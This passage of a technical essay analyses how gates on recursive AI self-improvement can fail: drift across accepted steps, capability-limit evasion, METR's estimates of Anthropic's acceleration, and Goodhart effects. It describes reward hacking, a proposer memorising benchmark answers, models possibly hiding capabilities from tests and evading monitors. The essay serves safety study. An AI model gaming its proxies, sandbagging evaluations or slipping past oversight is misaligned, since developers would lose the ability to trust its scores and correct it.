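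Limiting capacity keeps validation results trustworthy, but it doesn't limit how much the successor can differ from the incumbent. For example, a family of just two predictors that disagree on every input has a capacity of 1, yet switching from one to the other reverses every answer.

### How small steps add up

A limit on each change does not by itself limit their total. If each of $k$ accepted changes moves the parameters by at most $r$, then

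$$\|\theta_k-\theta_0\|\le\sum_{i=1}^{k}\|\theta_i-\theta_{i-1}\|\le kr,$$

and the total reaches $kr$ if all the steps point the same way. A hundred random steps in a space of many dimensions would end up only about $10r$ from the start, but a proposer that keeps pursuing the same goal may come much closer to $100r$. For the ball verifier, even the second step can be unsafe. The first may use up almost all of the margin, so a second ball of the same radius around the new version has no proof behind it.

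Changes in behaviour accumulate in the same way. If each update may move 0.25 percentage points of probability in every situation, then after 400 updates the policy may have nothing in common with the original. A guarantee that every round improves the score still holds, but a developer can no longer rely on similarity to the original to preserve behaviour the score does not measure, such as asking for permission. Under PPO's limit, only three updates with ratios just above 0.8 could reduce the probability of asking from 0.99 to about 0.51.

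The simplest remedy is to keep measuring distance from the original version. The system then never leaves the first ball, however many changes the gate accepts, but it also stops improving at the edge. A developer can instead limit the total distance the system moves over the whole run. Wang and colleagues do this for gradient descent by limiting the sum of the step sizes. If no gradient is longer than $G$ and the step sizes add up to at most $M$, the parameters can move no further than $GM$ in total. Under further assumptions, this also limits how much better the system does on its training data than on new data. One assumption is that the step sizes do not depend on the training data, which a system that adjusts its own training may well violate.

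To go further, the developer has to check the system again and draw a new ball around the version that passed, with a radius calculated from a new margin and a new Lipschitz constant. Scrivens tested this with a simulated robot arm, defining safety as a minimum reward. Over ten balls the reward rose, so the margin grew and the balls became larger. When Scrivens added obstacles for the arm to avoid, optimisation moved the arm closer to them. In a typical run, the margin shrank from 0.046 to 0.001 and the radius from 0.084 to 0.005. In one of five runs the gate accepted six unsafe candidates out of 400, which means at least one of its Lipschitz constants was wrong.

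The largest test used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, and trained about 1.26 million additional ones. At each of 200 training steps, the gate accepted the new version without testing if it was inside the current ball. Otherwise the gate tested the version on ten adversarial prompts and, if it passed, drew the next ball around it. Of the 200 versions, 158 fell inside a ball, and the other 42 all passed the test. The model ended up 234 radii from where it started.

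Scrivens presents this distance as evidence that a chain of balls can extend far from its starting point. But moving the centre 42 times, always to a point inside the current ball, reaches at most 43 radii from the start. Most of the distance must therefore have come from steps that jumped out of a ball, and the ten prompts were the only evidence that those steps were safe.

When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts, the model failed 20 of 49 checks, and the final version was unsafe by the paper's standard. Either training continued from versions that had failed, or the balls were too large. The second explanation is plausible because Scrivens calculated the radius from a margin of 1.0, yet the final model counted as unsafe with a score of 0.98. If a drop of 0.02 makes a model unsafe, the radius should have been at least 50 times smaller.

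## Measuring and limiting how much more capable each successor is

A successor can differ very little from its predecessor and still be far more capable. Suppose the coding agent repairs a certain kind of bug in 20% of attempts and can tell from a test whether a repair worked. Editing one line of its harness to allow ten attempts instead of one raises its success rate on such bugs to about 89%, if the attempts are independent. Limits on the distance between versions don't prevent such jumps. A developer who wants time to examine each successor before it builds the next would need to measure and limit the gain in capability.

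### Why an upper limit is harder to certify

Let $c(p)$ be the capability of version $p$. Limiting the capability gain would require $c(q)-c(p)\le\delta$ for every accepted candidate $q$. This is harder to certify than the lower bounds on capability used in the statistical gates, because every task a candidate solves is evidence for a lower bound. The limit requires an upper bound on what the candidate can do, and a failed task shows only that the candidate did not solve it on that occasion, with those tools and that time limit. An agent that solves 46 tasks in five minutes each might solve 60 if it had an hour for each.

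Suppose a candidate fails all of 100 independent tests of some dangerous skill. Its success rate is then below 3% with 95% confidence, since an agent with a 3% success rate would fail all 100 tests only about 4.8% of the time. But an agent with a 3% success rate that tries 100 times in real use has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also assumes that the candidate performed as well as it could on the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) on its models lists as a limitation that they might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. It also lists that capabilities could change suddenly with scale, in which case tests on smaller models would be a poor guide to the next one.

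### Benchmarks that run out

FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest part, Tier 4, came out in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A rule that no successor may gain more than ten percentage points on Tier 4 would have been a constraint in 2025, but any successor to Astra would comply with it, because only 2.4 points are left to gain.

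An index that places many benchmarks on one scale can postpone this problem, because harder benchmarks take over when easier ones fill up. Such indices usually borrow a formula from educational testing,

$$\Pr(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(c-d)}},$$

where $c$ is the system's ability, $d$ is the difficulty of the benchmark, and $a$ determines how steeply success rises with ability. By this formula, going from 97.6% to 99.9% takes as much additional ability as going from 5% to about 56%. Epoch AI publishes an index of this type, and Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI.

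The index still needs some benchmarks that the newest models cannot fully solve. Such benchmarks are becoming scarce, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. A point on the index also does not correspond to any particular amount of danger. Nobody can tell from the formula whether a five-point gain lets a system write better documentation or evade its monitors.

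### Loss and training compute

A language model's *pretraining loss* measures how badly it predicts text during the first stage of training, when it learns from large amounts of text, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached some milestone. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but finds three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

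The most serious is that loss does not register reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists these examples:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

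GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher, which is about a year's gain at the rate of progress before the recent acceleration. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that a company can shift its measured loss by changing how it organises training or formats the evaluation. He adds that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability. Since every company measures loss with its own code, outsiders can compare only how fast loss falls, not the loss values.

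Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is easier to define, but it misses improvements in algorithms. Kaplan writes that these have dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. After two years at that rate, a model trained at the same compute limit would match one trained with the old algorithms and 36 times as much compute. To hold capability constant, a regulator would have to divide the limit by six every year, which would require knowing the rate of algorithmic progress in advance.

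### What a version can lead to

All these measures concern what a version can do now. Recursive improvement also depends on what its descendants will be able to do, which its current performance may not predict. Wang and colleagues call this the *metaproductivity–performance mismatch*, and their Huxley-Gödel Machine takes descendants' results into account because of it. Its search beat earlier self-improving agents on two coding benchmarks and took less time. With GPT-5 mini as the underlying model, the resulting agent also outperformed SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, on a benchmark that the search had not used.

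Wang and colleagues wanted to find versions worth developing, but the mismatch between a version's own score and its descendants' scores is equally a problem for anyone trying to limit development. Suppose candidate A solves 46 tasks and none of its descendants solves more than 48, while candidate B solves 44 and leads within a few rounds to an agent that solves 80. Under a limit on immediate gains, B counts as the smaller change. To discover B's potential, the developer has to let B produce descendants and test them, and so run part of the process that the limit was supposed to control.

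### Gain per round and rounds per year

Progress per year is the average gain per successor multiplied by the number of successors per year, and a gate limits only the gain per successor. If that limit were five AECI points, a company could still match Anthropic's recent trend of about 29 points a year by introducing six successors a year.

A developer can also comply with a limit by dividing a large gain into smaller steps. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum comment on Anthropic's scores, dprkay (2026) points out two pairs of models that look like earlier and later stages of the same training run. The gap within each pair is 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks' progress at the recent rate. If each saved stage counts as a successor, hardly any successor is much more capable than the last. A limit is harder to evade if it applies to the total gain since the last version that people examined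 thoroughly.

If each version also speeds up work on the next, the number of rounds per year can rise steeply. For example, if the first round takes 90 days and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, any number of rounds will fit into 450 days. In practice, training runs and experiments take some minimum time, so the rounds cannot keep getting shorter. But until they reach that minimum, a limit on each round's gain would not slow them down, and people would have less time to examine each successor.

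A few data points don't always show which factor has changed. Claude Mythos Preview scored about eight points higher than the model Anthropic had released two months earlier, a gain that used to take about six months. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows how much the estimated growth rate depends on where a new trend is assumed to start. If it starts with Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it starts with Opus 4.6, the factor is 4.28. According to dprkay, a single jump with Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data quite well.

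### How fast Anthropic is moving

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, made the most thorough outside attempt to measure the pace of improvement inside an AI company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the study. From mid-August to the end of October 2026, a small team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, examined Anthropic from the inside. It held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

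METR estimates that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. The difference may mean that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be explained by a single step up at Mythos with no change in pace, but that the unreleased internal models make this explanation untenable.

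Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. Midway through, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR's own range is wider than the confidence interval, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

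### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

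If the guess is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why:

1. Capability grows through training compute and through better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and compute grows no faster than before, total growth can double only if algorithms improve three times as fast. If algorithms contributed two thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
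2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model that gives them equal weight, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Twice to three times as many discoveries therefore require four to nine times as much labour.
3. The easiest discoveries go first, so sustaining the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough figure for today is a factor of ten.

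Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. The agreement is limited evidence, because METR (2026) had criticised the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size and framing, and noted that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Controlled experiments can understate the benefit of AI. In a February 2026 study, METR (2026) found that developers withheld tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI, and these may be the tasks on which AI helps most.

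Output is easier to count than effort. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled the researchers' effective output. This inference depends on a line of code being worth as much as it was before 2025, which is doubtful now that AI writes most of the code.

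Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share due to AI below one half. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments as well. In the model that Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to

$$(\text{labour})^{0.55}\times(\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

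If both inputs grow by the same factor, research compute accounts for 45% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale. This correction is fair, though the incentive to add compute is not evidence of how much Anthropic added. The correction matters less for safety than for assigning credit for the acceleration, since the extra compute was worth buying largely because AI had made the researchers faster.

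The dispute matters more for deciding what to limit. If experiments depend heavily on compute, restricting research compute would slow every part of the loop, whatever the benchmarks show. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define which uses of compute such a restriction should cover. They would rather the definition include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, because companies will be tempted to relabel what they do.

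### Thresholds on the pace

Anthropic's safety policy already includes a threshold of this sort. As Cotra describes it, the company crosses the threshold when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automating research is a plausible cause. Cotra concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has crossed it. In its filing to go public, Anthropic says that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

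The company's August report said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the report's private version. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

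A confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A threshold on such an uncertain quantity needs a rule for unclear cases, and for a safety limit the natural rule is to act once the upper end of the interval reaches the threshold. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to act already, given METR's interval. The rule also gives a company a reason to measure its progress more precisely, whereas waiting until the lower end reaches the threshold rewards imprecise measurement.

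In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Jackson approaches thresholds by looking at how the work is arranged, asking how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. For the coding agent, such a line might separate an agent whose edits a person approves from one that installs its own. Anyone can check which side a system falls on without estimating a growth rate, but the line does not limit how capable the system becomes on either side.

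No single number seems adequate, and Kaplan proposes combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly reporting figures on the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents, and the allocation of compute. These figures would give outsiders earlier warning, but they would still be estimates about the past, while the decision at a gate is about a successor that nobody has used yet.

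### Safety that depends on limited ability

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

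A safety argument that relies on a system's limited ability gets weaker with each successful round of self-improvement. To cause a catastrophe, a system must be able to cause one, it must act in a way that would lead to one, and the safeguards must fail. Suppose the probabilities are 1%, 10% and 20%, each given the ones before it. The risk is then 0.02%. If a successor is 90% likely to have the ability and nothing else changes, the risk is 1.8%, or 90 times as high. The other two factors will probably change too, since a more capable system is also better at getting past safeguards.

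A finding that the current model is too weak to do harm applies only to models no stronger than that one, so a developer cannot carry it over to a more capable successor. But a proof that a sandbox blocks certain writes remains valid for the successor, provided that the proof's assumptions still hold.

### Theorems that put a ceiling on self-improvement

Limits on each round would matter less if self-improvement had to stop by itself at a harmless level. Hector Zenil proved in 2026 that models degenerate if their training data come increasingly from their own earlier versions. The mechanism is visible in a simplified case where each model learns from $n$ random outputs of the one before and reproduces exactly the frequencies in that sample. A phrase missing from one sample can never return. The chance that two random outputs differ is multiplied on average by $1-1/n$ each round, so it tends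 to zero.

With a million samples per round, however, this chance takes about 693,000 rounds to halve. The argument also assumes that no outside information enters. When the coding agent keeps only repairs that pass a test, the test adds information every round, so the simplified model no longer applies.

Computability theory gives a ceiling of another kind. Let $K(p)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the code of version $p$. If the loop is deterministic and receives nothing from outside, anyone can reproduce version $n$ by starting with version $0$ and running the loop for $n$ rounds. Hence

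$$K(p_n)\le K(p_0)+2\log_2 n+C,$$

with a constant $C$ that does not depend on $n$. In this sense, a million rounds add at most about 40 bits to what was already there, apart from the constant. Every successor's answers were also computable from the start, because the first version contained, in effect, instructions for producing all the others.

This bound is correct but almost useless for judging danger, because it ignores how long a computation takes. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero began in 2017 with the rules and random moves, learned only from games against itself, and became stronger than any human player. The rules of Go and the program's learning algorithm have a short description, so it gained very little as measured by $K$. In practice, it gained the ability to find good moves within seconds.

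Chen and colleagues conclude in their July 2026 survey that three things still limit open-ended self-improvement: its need for outside feedback, the collapse of models trained on their own output, and compute. They base this on what current evidence can measure, so it describes present systems more than future ones. To rely on such a ceiling on capability for safety, someone would have to show that it lies below the level at which a system becomes dangerous, and none of these results places either level on a common scale.

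The economic question is whether the loop can speed itself up when compute stays fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more research produces more capable AI. METR's findings led Davidson to judge the first link much stronger than before. On the second, a doubling of speed without faster growth in compute is evidence that compute is not yet a tight bottleneck, though it could become one later. Davidson thinks self-sustaining acceleration may or may not follow. Even without it, Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, and doubts that people could cope with that.

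## When the certified score rises and the intended goal does not

A gate can make no mistakes about the measured score while the true score, which is how well the system does what people want, falls. The proofs, tests and limits in the earlier sections apply to scores that somebody can compute, and they protect the true score only if it rises with the measured one. Self-improvement makes this less likely, because a search for high measured scores also finds candidates whose measured scores overstate their true ones.

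### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when people rely on them for control. A common short version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens. All of them can affect the coding agent, whose proxy score is the number of benchmark tasks it solves within five minutes each.

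- *Regressional*: a benchmark result is true ability plus some error. The version with the highest result probably has high ability, but it probably also has an error in its favour.
- *Extremal*: the proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes, like a wind gauge that reads too low in storms beyond its design limit. Among early versions of the agent, the faster ones are better because they waste less work. Once no waste is left, the agent can only get faster by skipping tests that it should run on its own repairs.
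- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal have a common cause, so raising the proxy alone does nothing for the goal. Suppose that good versions write long explanations because they understand the bug. A gate that rewards long explanations will get them, but the repairs will be no better.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with goals of its own acts on the proxy. A proposer that benefits from acceptances might recognise the benchmark's tasks and store the answers.

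*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar causal example, in which a learned score rewards long answers because informative answers happen to be long. The paper leaves adversarial effects out of its predictions because language models were then too weak to produce them, and it warns that the predictions might fail for stronger models. Extremal effects are also hard to anticipate because, according to *Embedded Agency*, they involve a sharp change in behaviour that ordinary cases do not reveal.

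### How much of a measured gain is real

The regressional case is simple to calculate. Let $J$ be a candidate's true success rate and $M=J+E$ its benchmark result, where $E$ is the error. Suppose the proposer offers 1,000 candidates whose true success rates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The errors have the same standard deviation and are independent of $J$.

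1. The variances add up, so the benchmark results have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}\approx2.83$ points.
2. The best of 1,000 normal draws lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore appears to be about 9.2 points better than a typical candidate.
3. Ability and error contribute equally to the variation, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's lead. The real advantage is about 4.6 points.

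Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also fairly harmless, because the winner is still better than a typical candidate. *Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest variant to beat, since a developer who knows the two variances can use Bayes' rule to correct the estimate, which here means halving every apparent gain. The correction makes the forecast accurate but leaves the candidates in the same order, so it doesn't help the gate select a better one.

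New test data removes only part of the error. Some of it is chance, for instance when the benchmark happens to contain bugs that suit one candidate. The rest is a lasting mismatch between the benchmark and the goal. Benchmark bugs may come with clear reports, for example, while users' reports are vague. A version that relies on clear reports will then score too high on every new sample from the same source. If chance and mismatch each contribute half of the error's variance, the winner's lead of 9.2 points divides as follows:

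| Part of the lead | Points | After a retest on fresh tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Real advantage | 4.6 | remains |
| Lasting mismatch | 2.3 | remains |
| Chance | 2.3 | disappears |

The retest shows an advantage of about 6.9 points, and more tasks from the same source will only make that estimate more precise. A Statistical Gödel Machine could validly certify the improvement, even though a third of the lead comes from the mismatch between the test tasks and the users' bugs. To reduce the mismatch, the developer needs tasks that look more like those bugs.

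### Rare errors of enormous size

Selection still helps in this example because large errors are about as rare as large improvements. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where large errors are much more common. It considers a language model that learns to maximise a proxy score while a penalty on KL divergence keeps it close to the original model.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target average score and any positive limit on KL divergence from the original model, some policy reaches the target within the limit. The policy only has to make answers with extreme scores slightly more likely. Suppose answers score 2 on average and the probability of a score above $t$ is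 $1/t^2$ for $t\geq 1$.

1. An answer with a score above one million comes up once in $10^{12}$ attempts. The new policy gives such answers once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise behaves as before.
2. These answers add at least $10^6/10^4=100$ to the average score.
3. The KL divergence is about 0.0017, well below the typical limit of 0.01 for one update.
4. Since 9,999 out of 10,000 answers are the same as before, average quality hardly changes unless quality itself can take extreme values.

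If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true score, the true score rises without limit as the penalty gets weaker, provided that it has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues find a similar contrast when a system accepts answers above some threshold and keeps raising it. With sufficiently heavy-tailed errors, the accepted answers are eventually no better on average than unselected ones, because a very high score nearly always comes from one huge error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher proxy score goes with a lower true value among the top scores.

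Kwa and colleagues tested which case applies in practice by examining two reward models, programs that learn to score text from human judgements. They scored 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one of the three distributions was ambiguous. An optimiser that searched for extreme scores also found nothing dangerous. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence it found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results are reassuring about those two models, but the theorem for light tails also requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think this is probably not the case.

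A bounded score prevents catastrophically large errors. The coding agent cannot solve more than 100% of its tasks, so no single version's score can be off by a million points. But a version that has stored all the answers can still score 100%.

### When a proxy cannot be gamed

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines which proxies are safe to raise without limit. It calls a pair of scores *hackable* if they rank some two policies in opposite order. If a proxy and the true score are not hackable, a gate that accepts only increases in the proxy will never accept a change that lowers the true score.

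One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is safe. A plan that cleans more of these two rooms than another gains at least one room and loses at most the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

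Once policies can act at random, such safe simplifications disappear. Skalse and colleagues prove that if neither score is constant and the pair is unhackable over all policies, the two scores must rank every policy in exactly the same order. The proof is short for policies that may draw lots at the start and then stick to the result:

1. Some policy is best by both scores, and some policy is worst by both. Let a mixture follow the best one with probability $\lambda$ and the worst one otherwise. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1, both scores rise steadily from their minimum to their maximum.
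2. Take any other policy. Its true score equals that of the mixture with some $\lambda=a$, and its proxy score equals that of the mixture with some $\lambda=b$.
3. If $a$ and $b$ were different, the mixture halfway between them would beat the policy by one score and lose to it by the other, so the pair would be hackable.
4. Hence $a=b$ for every policy, and both scores give the same ranking.

The theorem also holds when only policies with a nearly maximal proxy score are considered. For a finite set of policies, however, unhackable proxies that differ from the true ranking always exist, unless all the policies behave alike. A coding agent whose harness must fit into a fixed number of bytes has finitely many versions, so some safe simplification of its goal exists, but the developer would have to know a great deal about the true ranking to find it.

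The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because a proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the wrong order, including policies that no search would ever reach. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and hacking occurs only if the policy with the highest proxy reward earns less true reward than the starting policy. This seems closer to what a developer worries about, but it covers only the end of the process, and a system that improves in steps can lose a lot of true reward before then.

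### Every update accepted, every update worse

Moser and colleagues prove this for a gate that is both sound and complete for its proxy. The true score $J$ is the number of tasks on which a program eventually outputs 1, and the proxy $J_T$ counts only those on which it does so within $T$ steps. Because of this time limit, the gate can compute the proxy exactly, so the proof does not rely on their undecidability theorems.

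Moser and colleagues construct programs $p_0,p_1,\dots,p_k$ for $2k$ tasks. Program $p_i$ answers the first $i$ tasks correctly at once and gives a wrong answer to the last $i$. On the tasks in between, it waits for $T+1$ steps and then answers correctly. With $k=3$ there are six tasks:

| Version | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Proxy score $J_T$ | True score $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
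| $p_0$ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| $p_1$ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| $p_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $p_3$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one late answer on time and turns another late answer into a wrong one. The gate detects only the gain, because late answers already counted as failures. The proxy rises every round while the true score falls from 6 to 3. For the coding agent, this would mean becoming faster at easy repairs while giving up on bugs that take longer than five minutes.

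This decline doesn't require a clever or hostile proposer, but the proposition shows only that such a series exists, not that it is likely. A program that answers all six tasks correctly has the highest possible value of both scores, and the gate would accept it at any point. The system in the example declines because nobody proposes that program. So selecting by a proxy can lower the true score even when the same program maximizes both, if the available candidates are bad enough.

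The decline is easy to miss at the end because the two scores agree exactly for $p_3$. In an audit of the final version alone, the proxy would look perfectly accurate. To detect the decline, the developer has to keep old versions and compare them with the new one. Moser and colleagues recommend a fixed time limit for ordinary rounds and an occasional evaluation with a much longer limit, so that late answers count again. They leave open how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapts to the evaluation schedule.

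### What would be enough

The system cannot drift far if the proxy is never far from the true score. Suppose that $|M(x)-J(x)|\le\varepsilon$ for every version $x$ that the system could reach, and that the gate accepts only increases in $M$. After any number of rounds $n$,

$$J(x_n)\;\ge\;M(x_n)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;M(x_0)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;J(x_0)-2\varepsilon.$$

The total loss is at most $2\varepsilon$, however many times the system changes. By the same reasoning, once the proxy has risen by more than $2\varepsilon$, the true goal must have improved too. If the benchmark is always within three points of the true success rate, and the benchmark score rises from 40% to 60%, the true rate has risen by at least 14 points.

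A bound on the error of each *step* is much weaker than a bound on the error of each version. Suppose we know only that the measured change differs from the true change by at most $\eta$ in any one round. The true gain after $n$ rounds is then at least the measured gain minus $n\eta$. If every accepted change raises the benchmark score by half a point and $\eta$ is one point, the true score may fall by half a point each time. After 40 rounds, the benchmark score has risen by 20 points and the true score may have fallen by 20. A bound on every version's error prevents errors from accumulating this way. If the benchmark overrates one version, the next version has to beat that inflated score, so the errors of the intermediate versions cancel out.

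The stronger bound is hard to establish because measuring the gap between $M$ and $J$ requires assessing $J$, which is difficult enough that the developer uses a proxy instead. Ordinary versions also don't represent the ones that a search will find. Suppose experts examine 1,000 randomly chosen versions and find no gap of more than three points. The developer can then be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such versions exceed that limit. But a loop that goes through 100,000 candidates could still encounter nearly 300 of them, and the gate will favour those whose errors raise $M$.

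Wang and colleagues' capacity limits bound the error for all versions at once, but only the part due to chance. They ensure that a validation set represents the source it came from, but that source may not represent what users need.

A developer can sometimes remove a mismatch by restricting the system. If every version must provably finish within $T$ steps, the scores with and without the time limit are equal, and $\varepsilon$ is zero for this kind of mismatch. The programs $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ would not be eligible. For vaguer goals, such as code that maintainers find easy to work with, the best available substitute is probably to have people regularly compare the current version with the starting version. If they do this accurately every ten rounds, the loss can reach at most $10\eta$ before they notice it.

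### Stopping early

A proxy is often useful at first and misleading later, so a developer could stop optimising it before it becomes misleading. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often proxies become misleading in this way, using small artificial environments such as grids in which an agent walks to a goal. They made the proxies by mixing the true reward with a random one in different proportions. In 19.3% of the experiments, stronger optimisation of the proxy first raised the true reward and then lowered it. This percentage depends on how they generated the proxies, so it is not an estimate for real benchmarks.

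They explain the drop geometrically. In these environments, a policy's total reward is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each situation. One can therefore picture the true reward and the proxy as two directions with an angle between them. Optimisation moves in the proxy's direction until it reaches the edge of what any policy can do, then turns to follow the edge. After such a turn, the path may lead away from the true reward.

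If the developer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most $\theta$, any step less than $90^\circ-\theta$ from the proxy's direction is certain to increase the true reward. When $\theta=30^\circ$, this covers any step less than $60^\circ$ from the proxy's direction. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping method that provably avoids the drop in true reward. In their experiments it prevented every drop, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average.

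That is a lot to give up for a guarantee that, much like the bound $\varepsilon$, also requires knowing how wrong the proxy can be. Edits to an agent's code also lack this kind of geometry. In practice, the coding agent's developer could only stop when a more resource-intensive measurement no longer improves, and if the developer does this often enough, that measurement becomes another target.

### Choosing at random among good candidates

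Another remedy is to optimise less. Jessica Taylor proposed *quantilizers* in 2016, and Skalse and colleagues mention them as a possible alternative to maximising a reward. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions that the developer considers reasonably safe, such as the edits that human programmers tend to make. It then picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of that distribution, ranked by proxy score, instead of taking the highest-scoring action.

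With $q=10\%$, no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any kind of harm, including harm that nobody has thought of, this gives

$$\text{expected harm}\;\le\;\frac1q\times\text{expected harm under the base distribution}.$$

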